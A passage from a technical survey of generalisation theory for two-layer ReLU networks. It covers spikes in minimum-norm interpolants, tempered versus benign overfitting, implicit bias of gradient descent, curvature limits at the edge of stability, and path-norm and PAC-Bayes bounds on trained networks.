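The same function can therefore overfit in a tempered way under one loss and catastrophically under another. The outcome also depends on whether we consider the test error for a typical training set or the average over all training sets.

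### Spikes between close pairs of points

Joining neighbouring points with straight lines would avoid the divergence. Each line stays between the two labels it joins, so the error is tempered for every p. For a smooth target and many examples, the interpolant's mean squared distance from f* is about 2σ²/3, which gives a test error of about 5σ²/3.

The minimum-norm function with penalised offsets sometimes departs from these lines, because overshooting between inputs can remove a bend. Suppose four neighbouring inputs have labels −1, 1, 1 and −1, with gaps of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.001 between them. The straight-line fit rises with slope 2,000, runs flat at height 1 and falls with slope −2,000, so it bends twice in the same direction. If the neighbouring bends on both sides go the other way, the minimum-norm function replaces these two bends with one. It keeps rising past the second input until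 it meets the extension of the falling line, at a height of 11.

Both versions change the slope by 4,000 in total, so their norms are equal when the offsets are not penalised. Penalising the offsets gives the spike's single fold a slightly smaller norm. If the four inputs are centred on 0.5, these folds contribute 4,472.17 to the norm in the flat version and 4,472.14 in the version with the spike. The penalty therefore favours the version with a height of 11 over the one with a height of 1, by less than 0.001%.

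In general, the height of a spike is roughly the size of the noise multiplied by

(length of the middle gap) / (length of the longer outer gap).

A tall spike therefore needs two close pairs of inputs with a wider gap between them. With random inputs, the chance that the gaps within both pairs are shorter than a small fraction s of the average gap is about s². So the chance that a spike is taller than H times the noise falls as 1/H². The average of H^p is then proportional to 1/(2 − p) for p below 2 and infinite for p = 2, which explains why the threshold in the theorems is p = 2.

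The theorem gives no rate, but the same estimate suggests that the squared error diverges slowly. The squared height of the spikes, averaged over n examples, should grow roughly as log n, which only triples as n goes from a hundred to a million.

On an evenly spaced grid, a spike can at most double the height, so the overfitting is tempered for every p. The divergence therefore requires irregular spacing as well as noise.

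The average is infinite for a different reason, which arises at the ends of the interval. To the left of the second input, the interpolant follows the line through the first two points. If their inputs are very close together and their labels differ, this line is very steep and the error between 0 and the first input is very large. Such training sets are rare, but still likely enough to make the average infinite, even for the absolute loss.

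When the offsets are free, the straight-line fit and the spiky function are both minimum-norm interpolants, but only the straight-line fit has a bounded squared error for a typical training set. The norm therefore cannot explain the difference in error.

### Classification with flipped labels

The height of a spike matters less in classification, where only the sign of the output counts. In *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) study a simple task in which the correct label is always +1 and each training label is flipped to −1 with probability p. They look for networks with small weights that output at least 1 on every training input labelled +1 and at most −1 on every training input labelled −1. They measure error as the probability of predicting −1 on a new input.

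With one input variable, overfitting is tempered. Given enough examples, the error at any local minimum of the sum of squared weights lies between two constant multiples of p. For any point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, the proven range is wider, from order p⁵ to order √p.

For global minima, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, determine exactly every minimum-norm classifier for one-dimensional inputs, provided the labels switch at least three times and the offsets are free. Wherever neighbouring labels differ, the function passes through −1 and +1 at those two inputs and is straight between them, so it crosses zero exactly halfway. Between two switches, the function equals the label at the first and last inputs of the run and bends only towards zero, so it cannot cross zero between them. Before the first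 switch and after the last, it is a straight line leading away from zero.

These classifiers therefore give each new input the label of the nearest training input. In the task of Kornowski and colleagues, the error is the share of the interval whose nearest training input has a flipped label, which is p on average. Penalising the offsets reduces the number of folds to one for each run of equal labels, excluding the first and last runs, but leaves the predictions unchanged.

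With very many inputs, Kornowski and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign. They draw N training inputs uniformly from a sphere and require

- a dimension d of at least order N², up to logarithms,
- a flip probability p below a fixed constant,
- a sum of squared weights within a factor of order 1/√p of the smallest possible.

Under these conditions the error falls exponentially as d increases. The smallest-norm solution uses the offsets to produce a positive output everywhere, then corrects each flipped example separately. Random inputs in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so these corrections hardly affect the output for a new input.

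The setting is narrow. For 500 examples, N² is 250,000, before constants and logarithms. The argument also requires the correct label to be the same everywhere, so that the offsets can supply it, and Kornowski and colleagues do not know how to extend the argument to other targets. The result can fail without offsets, since a two-neuron network that lacks them and fits even one flipped label misclassifies at least half of all new inputs.

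Their experiments suggest that the change from tempered to benign overfitting is gradual. In two-layer networks trained on 500 and 2,000 examples, the error fell from roughly proportional to p towards zero as the dimension increased. When p was close to ½, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Networks with 50 and 3,000 neurons gave almost the same results, so width had little effect once the network could fit the labels.

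### Several inputs but a fixed number

Most practical problems lie between these extremes, with more than one input but far fewer inputs than the square of the number of examples. The closest general result uses Sobolev norms, which measure the size of a function's derivatives up to order k, averaged with some power p. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a fixed dimension, interpolants whose Sobolev norm is within a constant factor of the minimum have an error above the best possible, however many examples there are.

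The proof shows that many noisy examples are well separated from their neighbours. A function of limited norm cannot return to the target immediately after passing through such a label, so it is wrong throughout a small ball around the example. There are about as many of these balls as examples, and together they fill a constant share of the space. The same reasoning explains why the narrow spikes in the earlier table added so little error and needed such a large norm.

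The theorem does not cover the variation norm. It requires k to lie between d/p and 1.5d/p, but the variation norm with one input corresponds to k = 2 and p = 1, which is outside that range. With several inputs, the variation norm is not a Sobolev norm.

The variation norm adds up the absolute sizes of neurons, much as the l1 norm in linear regression adds up the absolute values of coefficients. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies the linear interpolant with the smallest l1 norm when every input is a scaled random sign. With constant probability, the interpolant's error above the best possible grows at least in proportion to σ² log n. Earlier work found benign overfitting for the same method with Gaussian inputs, so even in linear regression, whether overfitting is benign depends on the distribution of the inputs.

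A network can fit noise harmlessly in a fixed dimension if its neurons are suited to making narrow spikes. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves this for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. At the start of training, some neurons respond to broad regions and the rest to tiny caps of the sphere. The broad neurons learn an estimate of the target, as kernel ridge regression would, and the others fit what remains.

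If a is the size of a cap, the spikes have a root-mean-square size of at most √(n a^(d−1)) on new inputs. Park and colleagues choose a so that a^(d−1) is of order 1/n², which makes this bound of order 1/√n. Their result depends on the special initialisation, and the network stays close to a kernel method throughout training. They also show that a predictor from any fixed kernel needs a norm of at least order √n to fit the noise, which is why they make the caps shrink as n grows.

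Other work chooses among interpolating networks by a rule other than minimum norm. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for the smallest network that fits the labels, and for typical randomly drawn ones, without requiring a very high or very low input dimension. Its networks use threshold units and binary weights. *Deep lifts* (2026) also studies randomly drawn networks that fit the data, and proves an error bound that levels off at an amount proportional to the share of corrupted labels. None of these results settles what happens in minimum-variation-norm regression with a fixed input dimension above one.

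### Leaving the noise unfitted

Joshi and colleagues note that these complications do not arise if training balances the error against the norm. Under mild assumptions, the test error then converges to the best possible value. The earlier example with 100 evenly spaced points shows why. The target is now the bump of norm 8, centred on the interval, with the alternating noise of ±1 added to its labels. Training minimises half the average squared error plus λ times the norm, with λ = 0.005.

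| Function | Half the training error | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| The bump | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Minimum-norm interpolant | 0 | 196 | 196 |

The penalty hardly affects the bump but makes the interpolant hundreds of times worse than either alternative. Random noise requires a larger λ than alternating noise because neurons can fit it more closely.

The norm therefore explains how a wide network can avoid fitting noise when training can leave some error. When training must fit every label exactly, the network has to fit the noise too, however much that increases the norm, and preferring small norms no longer ensures good predictions.

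## Does gradient descent find small-norm networks on its own?

The guarantees so far apply to global minimisers, usually of a loss with an explicit penalty. In practice, gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest, often with no penalty in that loss. If it still tends to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, researchers call this tendency an implicit bias. The norm explanation would extend to ordinary training if this bias were towards solutions with small norms.

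### The cost of finding a global minimum

Even checking that a penalised network is optimal can be hard. Let r_i = y_i − f(x_i) be the residuals, and treat the offset as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. Adding a very small neuron of size s that points along a unit vector u can lower half the average squared error by about s |(1/n) Σ_i r_i relu(u·x_i)|, while the penalty rises by λs. When the width is unlimited, a network can therefore be optimal only if

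|(1/n) Σ_i r_i relu(u·x_i)| ≤ λ for every unit vector u.

The sum is linear in u as long as the same examples switch the neuron on, so searching any one of the regions described earlier is easy. Searching all of them is hard because there can be about 5 × 10²³ regions for 1,000 examples with 10 inputs. Liu and colleagues describe optimisation over the Barron space as normally NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their algorithm, which builds on the convex reformulation, is efficient only for low-rank data, where the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The number of regions then depends on the dimension of the subspace instead of d.

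A problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy for a particular dataset. The a priori guarantee of E and colleagues also does not require a global minimum, because training only has to bring the penalised loss down to that of the sampled network in the proof. But the proof does not show that gradient descent reaches this level.

### Classification with the logistic loss

The best evidence for a bias towards small variation norms comes from classification. With labels of ±1, the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))) is positive for every finite output. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its outputs lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the direction of a linear model's weights still converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. The margin is the smallest value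 of y_i f(x_i) over the training examples. Maximising it among functions of norm 1 is equivalent to minimising the norm among functions with a margin of at least 1, and for a linear model the norm is the Euclidean length of the weights. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard margin bounds then explain why such a classifier generalises.

Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for infinitely wide two-layer networks, with the variation norm in place of the Euclidean length. During training, each neuron's size grows multiplicatively, at a rate proportional to how much a neuron in its direction would improve a smoothed version of the margin. Neurons in the best directions therefore come to dominate the network. The maximum-margin function uses only these directions, so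 if this process converges, it converges to that function. The argument requires neurons in every direction at the start, because training can't grow neurons in a direction that has none.

Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes that the relative sizes of the neurons converge, and in 2020 they left open whether this always happens. They also give no bound on how long convergence takes. The proof requires a differentiable unit, so it covers squared ReLU units but not ReLU itself, although their experiments with ReLU networks agree with the theory. If training adjusts only the output weights, the limit maximises the margin for a kernel norm instead, and the network loses the advantage of adapting to a few relevant directions.

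A bias towards the maximum margin does not protect against label noise, because the maximum-margin classifier fits the wrong labels too. The consequences are the ones described earlier for minimum-norm interpolants.

### Regression with the squared loss

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero weights converges to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, because every update is a linear combination of the training inputs and only one exact fit has that form. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) extends this result to a single neuron with a strictly increasing activation, and shows that the result fails for a single ReLU neuron, relu(w·x).

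One of their examples has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 5, 5), with labels 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three whenever s is at most 1, and s = 0 gives the smallest norm. Gradient flow from zero ends with s between −0.22 and −0.20. At first, fitting the other two inputs increases the second weight, which makes the output on the third input positive. Because that input's label is 0, gradient flow then lowers the second and third weights. Once their sum is no longer positive, the third input stops affecting the weights. The other two inputs can't bring the third weight back to zero because their third coordinates are 0.

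The excess norm in this example is less than 0.1%, but that is enough to rule out exact norm minimisation. Vardi and Shamir prove that if gradient flow converged to the exact fit that minimises the same function of w for every dataset, that function would have to be constant for all nonzero w. When the output weight a is trained as well, a function of the weights can favour only balance between the layers, |a| = ‖w‖. A rule for two-layer networks of every width would have to cover this case, so no such rule can exactly favour small norms.

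The bias towards small norms can still hold approximately. For a single ReLU neuron that starts from zero and converges to an exact fit, Vardi and Shamir show that the final norm is at most twice the smallest possible. This is because gradient flow never moves the weight vector w further from any exact fit w*. Each example on which the neuron is active pulls w either towards agreement with w* or, if the label is zero, towards switching the neuron off, and neither movement increases the distance. Since the distance starts at ‖w*‖, the final w has norm at most 2‖w*‖. The argument requires an exact fit and a single neuron, so it does not settle what happens in wide networks.

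### Stopping at a simple solution

Training can also stop before it fits the noise. In *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024), Boursier and Flammarion study networks that start from very small weights. At first the outputs are close to zero, so the residuals are close to the labels and the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates strongly with the labels. With enough examples there are only a few such directions, and neurons that share one are pushed the same way and stay aligned. A wide network then behaves like one with only a few neurons.

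For a noisy linear target, the network provably ends up close to a least-squares fit when there are enough examples relative to the input dimension. Its training error stays well above zero even though it has enough neurons to interpolate. A norm penalty would produce the same outcome, but this result depends on the small initial weights, and a linear target is especially simple.

### Path norms with and without a penalty

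In 2018, E and colleagues measured the path norm of trained networks. They trained networks of 10,000 neurons to separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, and to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. They set the penalty constant to a tenth of λ_n, where λ_n is the smallest value their theorem covers. The figures are averages over five runs.

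| Data | Examples | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | l1 path norm / √n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | no | 100% | 84.5% | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | yes | 87.4% | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | no | 100% | 70.5% | 507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | yes | 91.0% | 72.0% | 0.43 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | no | 100% | 98.8% | 58 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | yes | 98.1% | 97.8% | 0.27 |
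| MNIST | 100 | no | 100% | 78.7% | 162 |
| MNIST | 100 | yes | 100% | 74.9% | 0.41 |

The penalty reduced the path norm by a factor of 200 to 1,200 but changed test accuracy by less than four percentage points, raising it on CIFAR-10 and lowering it on MNIST. A network can therefore have a small path norm with little loss of accuracy, but a small path norm cannot explain why the unpenalised networks predicted well. A function close to the one the unpenalised networks computed might still have a much smaller norm.

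Without the penalty, the path norm also grew with width, while with it the norm stayed almost constant. Much of the unpenalised norm may be left over from the initialisation, because removing neurons whose contributions cancel would not lower the loss that Adam was minimising. With the variances that E and colleagues report, the path norm before training averages about 1.3√(md), or 7,000 for the CIFAR-10 network. After training without a penalty, it was between 5,000 and 6,000.

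They also varied the scale of the initial weights for networks trained on 100 examples. The accuracy of unpenalised networks depended strongly on this scale, and penalised networks did significantly better than unpenalised ones when it was large.

### When a low training error is enough

The norm can grow without affecting the fit because neurons can cancel each other out. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021) rule this out in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* by requiring every output weight to be at least zero. A low training error then limits the norm at any width and for any training algorithm.

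Their networks have no offsets, and we can give every w_k length 1, so the norm is the sum of the a_k. If the average squared error is at most δ², the average prediction is at most the average absolute label plus δ. It is also at least the sum of the a_k times q, where q is the smallest average output of any neuron of length 1. So

sum of a_k ≤ (average |y_i| + δ) / q.

For standard Gaussian inputs, q is close to 0.4 once the number of examples exceeds order d log d. The theorem has larger constants, and limits the sum to about 21 if the labels average 1 in absolute value and δ = 0.1.

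Requiring non-negative output weights is a severe restriction, because it makes a sum of ReLU neurons convex. The function's slope along any line never decreases, so it cannot form a bump or return to the target after passing through a high noisy label. Gamarnik and colleagues also derive a generalisation guarantee, but for ReLU networks it requires on the order of d⁶ log³ d examples.

### How the step size limits curvature

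Finite step sizes give gradient descent another bias, even without a penalty or small initial weights. Near a minimum, the loss along a direction of curvature κ is approximately a parabola, κz²/2, where z is the signed distance from the minimum. A step of size η multiplies z by 1 − ηκ. With η = 0.1, the distance halves at each step if κ = 15, but grows by half if κ = 25. Gradient descent can therefore remain near a minimum only if the curvature in every direction is at most 2/η.

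A minimum that meets this condition is called stable. In experiments, the curvature often rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is known as the edge of stability. The curvature limit therefore describes the networks that gradient descent finds reasonably well, even if training has not fully converged.

For a two-layer ReLU network, the limit translates into a kind of norm. Suppose the network fits the data exactly and has a trainable constant added to its output. For neuron k, let

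- p_k be the share of training examples that switch it on,
- h_k be its average value of relu(v_k·x + b_k) on those examples,
- μ_k be the average of those inputs.

The curvature in a given direction of weight space is the average, over the examples, of the squared rate at which the prediction changes. In the direction of the average gradient of the predictions, this is at least the squared length of that average gradient. The average gradient has entry 1 for the added constant, p_k h_k for the output weight a_k, and a_k p_k (μ_k, 1) for the pair (v_k, b_k). Therefore

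curvature ≥ 1 + Σ_k [ (p_k h_k)² + a_k² p_k² (1 + ‖μ_k‖²) ]
≥ 1 + 2 Σ_k |a_k| p_k² h_k √(1 + ‖μ_k‖²).

The last step is the inequality that turned weight decay into a norm penalty: a sum of two squares is at least twice the product. Finally, h_k equals ‖v_k‖ times s_k, the average distance of the active examples from the fold. Since the curvature is at most 2/η,

Σ_k g_k |a_k| ‖v_k‖ ≤ 1/η − 1/2, where g_k = p_k² s_k √(1 + ‖μ_k‖²).

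The left-hand side is a weighted variation norm, which adds up the sizes of the neurons as before, but first multiplies each by a weight g_k that depends on the training inputs. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, prove the inequality for networks that have several input variables and do not fit the data exactly. The right-hand side then has an extra term, (R + 1) times the root-mean-square residual, where R is the length of the longest input vector.

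### Flatness is weaker than a small norm

The penalty on a neuron is proportional to the square of the share of examples on which it is active. If the other factors are equal, a neuron active on one example out of 512 can be about 65,000 times as large as one active on half of them and incur the same penalty.

A small norm guarantees that a flat version of the network exists. If a network fits the data exactly, is balanced and has scaled variation norm V, the gradient of each prediction has squared length at most 1 + 2(1 + R²)V, and the network's curvature has the same upper bound. With V = 10 and R = 1, the bound is 41, so gradient descent can stay at this network with any step size up to about 0.049. A flat network can still have a huge norm if its large neurons are rarely active.

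Memorising noise in this way adds almost nothing to the weighted norm. Suppose a neuron is active on only one example, x, and has to change the prediction there by e. Its size is e divided by the example's distance from the fold, and its weight includes the same distance as a factor, so the distance cancels. The neuron adds e√(1 + ‖x‖²)/n² to the norm, which is at most 1.41e/n² for inputs of length at most 1. With n = 512, correcting the predictions on all the examples by 1 adds less than 0.003 in total, while a step size of 0.9 allows a norm of 0.61.

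### Isolating points in high dimension

A neuron can isolate an example only if some hyperplane separates it from all the others. In one dimension, this is possible only for the first and last examples, so fitting most noisy labels requires a large norm. In high dimensions, it's possible for most examples. If inputs are spread uniformly over the unit ball, the share within 0.1 of the surface is 10% in one dimension, 65% in ten and 99.5% in fifty.

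A hyperplane at distance 0.9 from the centre of the ball cuts off a small cap. With ten inputs, this cap contains about 1.4 of every 100,000 points in the ball. If it contains one of 512 training examples, it almost certainly contains no other. Many such caps fit in the ball without overlapping, and the number that fit grows exponentially with d.

For this distribution, Liang and colleagues calculate that the penalty on a neuron whose fold is at distance t from the centre is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2) near the surface, up to constants that depend on d. The share of points where the neuron is active falls as (1 − t)^((d+1)/2). Squaring this share gives d + 1 factors of 1 − t, and the average distance of those points from the fold adds one more.

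They then bound the generalisation gap over all networks that satisfy the curvature limit, assuming bounded labels and bounded network outputs. The gap is at most of order

n^(−1/(2d+2)),

up to logarithms and constants that depend on d. The proof divides the ball into a core and a shell of thickness ε. The shell contains a share of the examples proportional to ε, so it can add only that much to the gap, even if the network is very irregular there. In the core, every fold has a price of at least order ε^(d+2), so the ordinary variation norm is at most of order ε^(−(d+2)) and the usual bounds apply. Choosing ε to balance the two parts gives the rate.

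Liang and colleagues also prove that no bound for this class can fall faster than

n^(−2/(d+1)).

Their construction puts one neuron, with a positive or negative sign, on each of many disjoint caps. Each cap is small enough to contain about one example, whose noisy label gives little information about the neuron's sign. The total weighted norm is still tiny.

The next table shows the factor by which the number of examples must grow to cut each rate to a tenth. The small-norm column uses the earlier Rademacher bound, which falls as n^(−1/2). Liang and colleagues quote a slower rate of about n^(−1/4) for networks trained with weight decay. That rate would require 10,000 times as many examples, but it does not worsen with dimension either.

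| Inputs | Small norm | Flat networks, lower bound | Flat networks, upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 100 | 3 × 10⁵ | 10²² |
| 100 | 100 | 3 × 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁰² |

The true rate could be anywhere between the last two columns, both of which show the curse of dimensionality. But the lower bound is for the worst flat network, and gradient descent might find a better one.

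They also bound a network's squared distance from f* at the training inputs by order n^(−(d+3)/(2d²+6d+3)), provided the network fits every example at least as closely as f* does. A network that averages out the noise will usually violate this condition, which they call mild, because it will fit some examples less closely than f* does.

### What large steps find in practice

To see which networks gradient descent actually finds, Liang and colleagues drew 512 inputs uniformly from the ten-dimensional unit ball. The labels were a linear function of the input plus noise of variance 1. They trained a network of 2,048 neurons in two ways and measured its mean squared distance from the noiseless target at the training inputs:

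| Training | Mean squared distance from the target | Neuron activity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step size 0.9, no weight decay | 1.105 | each on for at most about 10% of examples |
| Step size 0.01, weight decay 0.1 | 0.055 | all remain active |

A network that fits all the noise scores about 1 on this measure, so the first network had memorised the labels. The curvature of its loss oscillated around 2/η, which was 2.2 here, as the theory of stable minima predicts. Its neurons kept large weights but were active on few examples, which Liang and colleagues call neural shattering.

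The comparison changes the step size and the weight decay together, so it does not separate their effects. But the theory predicts that larger steps lead to flatter minima, which makes the large-step network's failure more informative. The target varies so little over the ball that predicting zero everywhere would score about 0.083, so 0.055 is only a modest improvement. Ordinary linear regression would do better, with a score of about 0.02.

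A second experiment varied the number of inputs from 1 to 5 and the number of examples, n, from 32 to 512. With a step size of 0.2 and no weight decay, the error fell more slowly with n as the number of inputs increased, and with five inputs it fell only as about n^(−0.1). With weight decay and a smaller step size, it fell faster than n^(−0.5) for every number of inputs tested.

### Data that are hard to isolate

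Real inputs do not fill a ball uniformly. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, examine how the shape of the data changes the result. They first consider distributions in which the share of inputs within ε of the surface of the ball is proportional to ε^α. A smaller α puts more of the data near the surface. They prove a lower bound of order

n^(−2α/(d−1+2α)),

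which agrees with the earlier one when α = 1. With ten inputs, the exponent is 0.53 for α = 5, 0.18 for α = 1 and 0.02 for α = 0.1.

If all the inputs lie on the unit sphere, the curvature limit gives no protection. A hyperplane can isolate every example, so one neuron per example can fit any labels. When the labels lie between −D and D, the curvature of this network is at most

1 + (D² + 2)/n.

For 1,000 examples and D = 1, this is 1.003, and gradient descent can remain at the network with any step size below about 1.99. The same construction fits both random and true labels. It depends on the offsets, because without them every fold passes through the centre and every neuron is active on half the sphere. Without offsets, the gap falls at about the rate n^(−1/4) for inputs spread uniformly over the sphere.

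Low-dimensional structure also helps. Suppose the inputs lie in a few balls of dimension m, each in its own flat subspace. On a line, for example, a neuron's fold is a single point, and the neuron can isolate only the examples at the ends, however many input coordinates there are. Liang and colleagues prove that the gap is then at most of order

n^(−1/(2m+4)),

with m in place of d in the exponent, though the constants may still depend on d. This removes the worst of the problem but does not match a small norm. Even for m = 1, reducing the bound to a tenth takes a million times as many examples.

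One experiment compared two sets of inputs with 50 coordinates, one spread over a sphere and the other along 20 lines. The noise variance was 1 and the training procedure was the same for both. At the training inputs, the trained network's mean squared distance from the noiseless target was 1.02 for the sphere and 0.07 for the lines. Another experiment used the same function, with noise, to label 30,000 MNIST images and 30,000 Gaussian inputs. The network soon interpolated the Gaussian data, but resisted fitting the noise on MNIST for tens of thousands of steps. MNIST images do not lie exactly on a few flat subspaces, so approximate structure seems to help as well.

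### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same neuron to many small patches of the input and combines the results. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer version that averages each neuron's output over all the patches. The limit on curvature again becomes a limit on a weighted norm, but the weight the norm gives each neuron now depends on the share of patches that activate it.

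This restores a useful rate on the sphere, where fully connected networks had no guarantee. Each coordinate of a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. If m is much smaller than d, patches of m coordinates therefore mostly cluster near zero, where a hyperplane cannot easily isolate one. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere and a fixed patch size, the gap falls at a rate that approaches n^(−1/6) as d grows, up to constants that depend on d. For patches of 9 coordinates out of 1,000, the rate is already n^(−0.166).

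Small patches alone are not enough. If all patches have length at most 1 and every example with a non-zero label has a patch of length exactly 1 that occurs nowhere else, a neuron can isolate that patch. The network can then fit any labels with a curvature only slightly above 1.

Natural images seem to be a favourable case. Liang and colleagues sampled ten million 3 × 3 pixel patches from CIFAR-10, each with 27 colour values. Three directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the patches, compared with more than 100 for whole images. They then trained a convolutional and a fully connected network of equal width on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, using a step size of 0.2. Both reached the edge of stability, with curvature near 10. The fully connected network interpolated the noise, while the convolutional network's training error levelled off near the noise level and its error on new images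 was much lower.

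## Do norm bounds say anything about networks trained in practice?

A norm bound could be useful for real networks if it were small enough to guarantee that a particular network predicts well. A bound too large for that could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, giving lower values to those with smaller generalisation gaps. But even a correct ranking would not prove that a small norm causes a small gap, because something else, such as the number of layers, might control both.

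### The path norm during training

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, tracked a path-norm bound while a network learned. They trained a two-layer ReLU network of 600 neurons by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 55,000 MNIST images, which they had sorted into two classes. For a network of l1 path norm P, the bound is

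error rate ≤ margin loss + (8P/γ) √(ln(2d)/n) + a small term for the failure probability.

The margin loss of an example is 1 if the network misclassifies it, 0 if the network classifies it correctly by a margin of at least γ, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. With 784 pixels and 55,000 images, the middle term of the bound is 0.093P/γ, so the bound exceeds 1 if the path norm P is more than about 11γ.

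Initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.04 would have given a path norm of roughly 400 before training, so Dziugaite and Roy reduced the standard deviation to 0.0001 to start the bound at a meaningful value. The bound still became vacuous within the first pass through the data, before the training error fell much below chance. The margins grew during training, but the path norm grew faster. Their bound values are slightly optimistic, because they chose the best γ after training without the correction that a rigorous bound requires.

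Adding a path-norm penalty improved the bound only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network fit the training data poorly. At the two reported strengths, the training error settled at about 20% and 30%. The stronger penalty brought the bound on the error rate below 1, but not below 0.5, the error rate of random guessing.

The penalised networks of E and colleagues, described earlier, balanced fit and norm much better. If the loss changes no faster than the prediction, the main term of their own bound is about 4 for the network trained on 60,000 MNIST images with the penalty, and about 900 without it. A penalty can therefore bring the bound much closer to a useful value with little loss of accuracy, but a bound of 4 is still vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

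Dziugaite and Roy did obtain useful numbers from a different kind of bound, called PAC-Bayes. It applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a region around the trained weights. The bound is small if most networks in that region fit the data and the region is not too far from a distribution fixed before training. For several architectures, the bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 16% to 22%, while the error rate on held-out images was about 3%. Centring the fixed distribution on the random starting weights worked much better than centring it on zero.

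More recent PAC-Bayes bounds also give meaningful values for some two-layer networks. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, describe one that applies to networks with GELU or error-function units and has no additional factor of the width. They call the earlier norm-based bounds "largely vacuous by large margins".

### Much of the norm is there before training

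Random starting weights explain part of the problem. Suppose every output weight starts at +1/√m or −1/√m, with a random sign, and every w_k has length 1. The scaled variation norm is then

m × (1/√m) × 1 = √m,

which is 100 at width 10,000 and 1,000 at width one million. The network has learned nothing yet. Its outputs are also small, because contributions with random signs mostly cancel.

Merging neurons would not reduce this norm, because randomly drawn neurons almost never share a fold. As with the near-duplicates described earlier, the function itself has a large norm, but a function close to it has a far smaller one.

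Learning may need only a small movement from this starting point. If each w_k moves by c/√m, the total movement, weighted by the output weights, is

m × (1/√m) × (c/√m) = c,

at any width. At width 10,000 with c = 5, each neuron moves by only 5% of its length. These small changes can still alter the output substantially, because training coordinates them so that they add up instead of cancelling.

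This suggests measuring the norm from the starting weights instead of from zero. If training adjusts only the hidden layer, the starting function is the same for every network in the class. A single fixed function has zero Rademacher complexity, so only the movement of the weights contributes to the complexity of the class.

Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Generalization in Deep Networks* (2019), measured how far SGD moves the weights and found that the distance settles at a value that does not depend on width. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), leaves open why this happens and whether it is enough to explain generalisation.

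### A bound that falls with width

In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues compared norm bounds on two-layer networks of 8 to 32,768 neurons. They trained the networks with SGD and no weight decay on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 neurons were enough to fit every training label, but wider networks still had lower test error.

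As width increased, the total length of the hidden weights eventually grew, while their distance from the starting weights shrank. Training turned the weight vectors almost perpendicular to their starting directions in narrow networks but hardly turned them in wide ones.

Their bound makes use of this. Let W be the list of all the hidden weights, W⁰ their starting values and a the list of output weights. For one output and inputs of length at most 1, the bound on the gap is of order

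‖a‖ (‖W − W⁰‖ + ‖W⁰‖_s) / (γ√n) + √(m/n),

where ‖W⁰‖_s is the most by which the starting weights can stretch any input. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this was the only norm bound that fell as the networks widened, even at about 100 million parameters. The others fell at first and then rose steeply.

The last term, √(m/n), does grow with width, because the proof has to allow for a separate limit on each neuron. For 32,768 neurons and 50,000 images it is 0.81, before constants and logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues found it small compared with the first term in their experiments. They also proved a version of the bound without it, but with a weaker first term.

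Each of these bounds has the form √(C/n), where C is an effective capacity and n is the number of training examples. C was much larger than n, so the bounds exceeded 1 and guaranteed nothing about test error. The new bound still ranked networks of different widths correctly. It also distinguished networks trained on true labels from those trained on random ones, and the margins divided by the new measure matched how well the networks generalised.

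### Ranking thousands of networks

Many things besides width affect generalisation. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each. The settings included width, depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The researchers stopped each run at nearly the same training loss, because differences in that loss would help to predict the gap between training and test performance.

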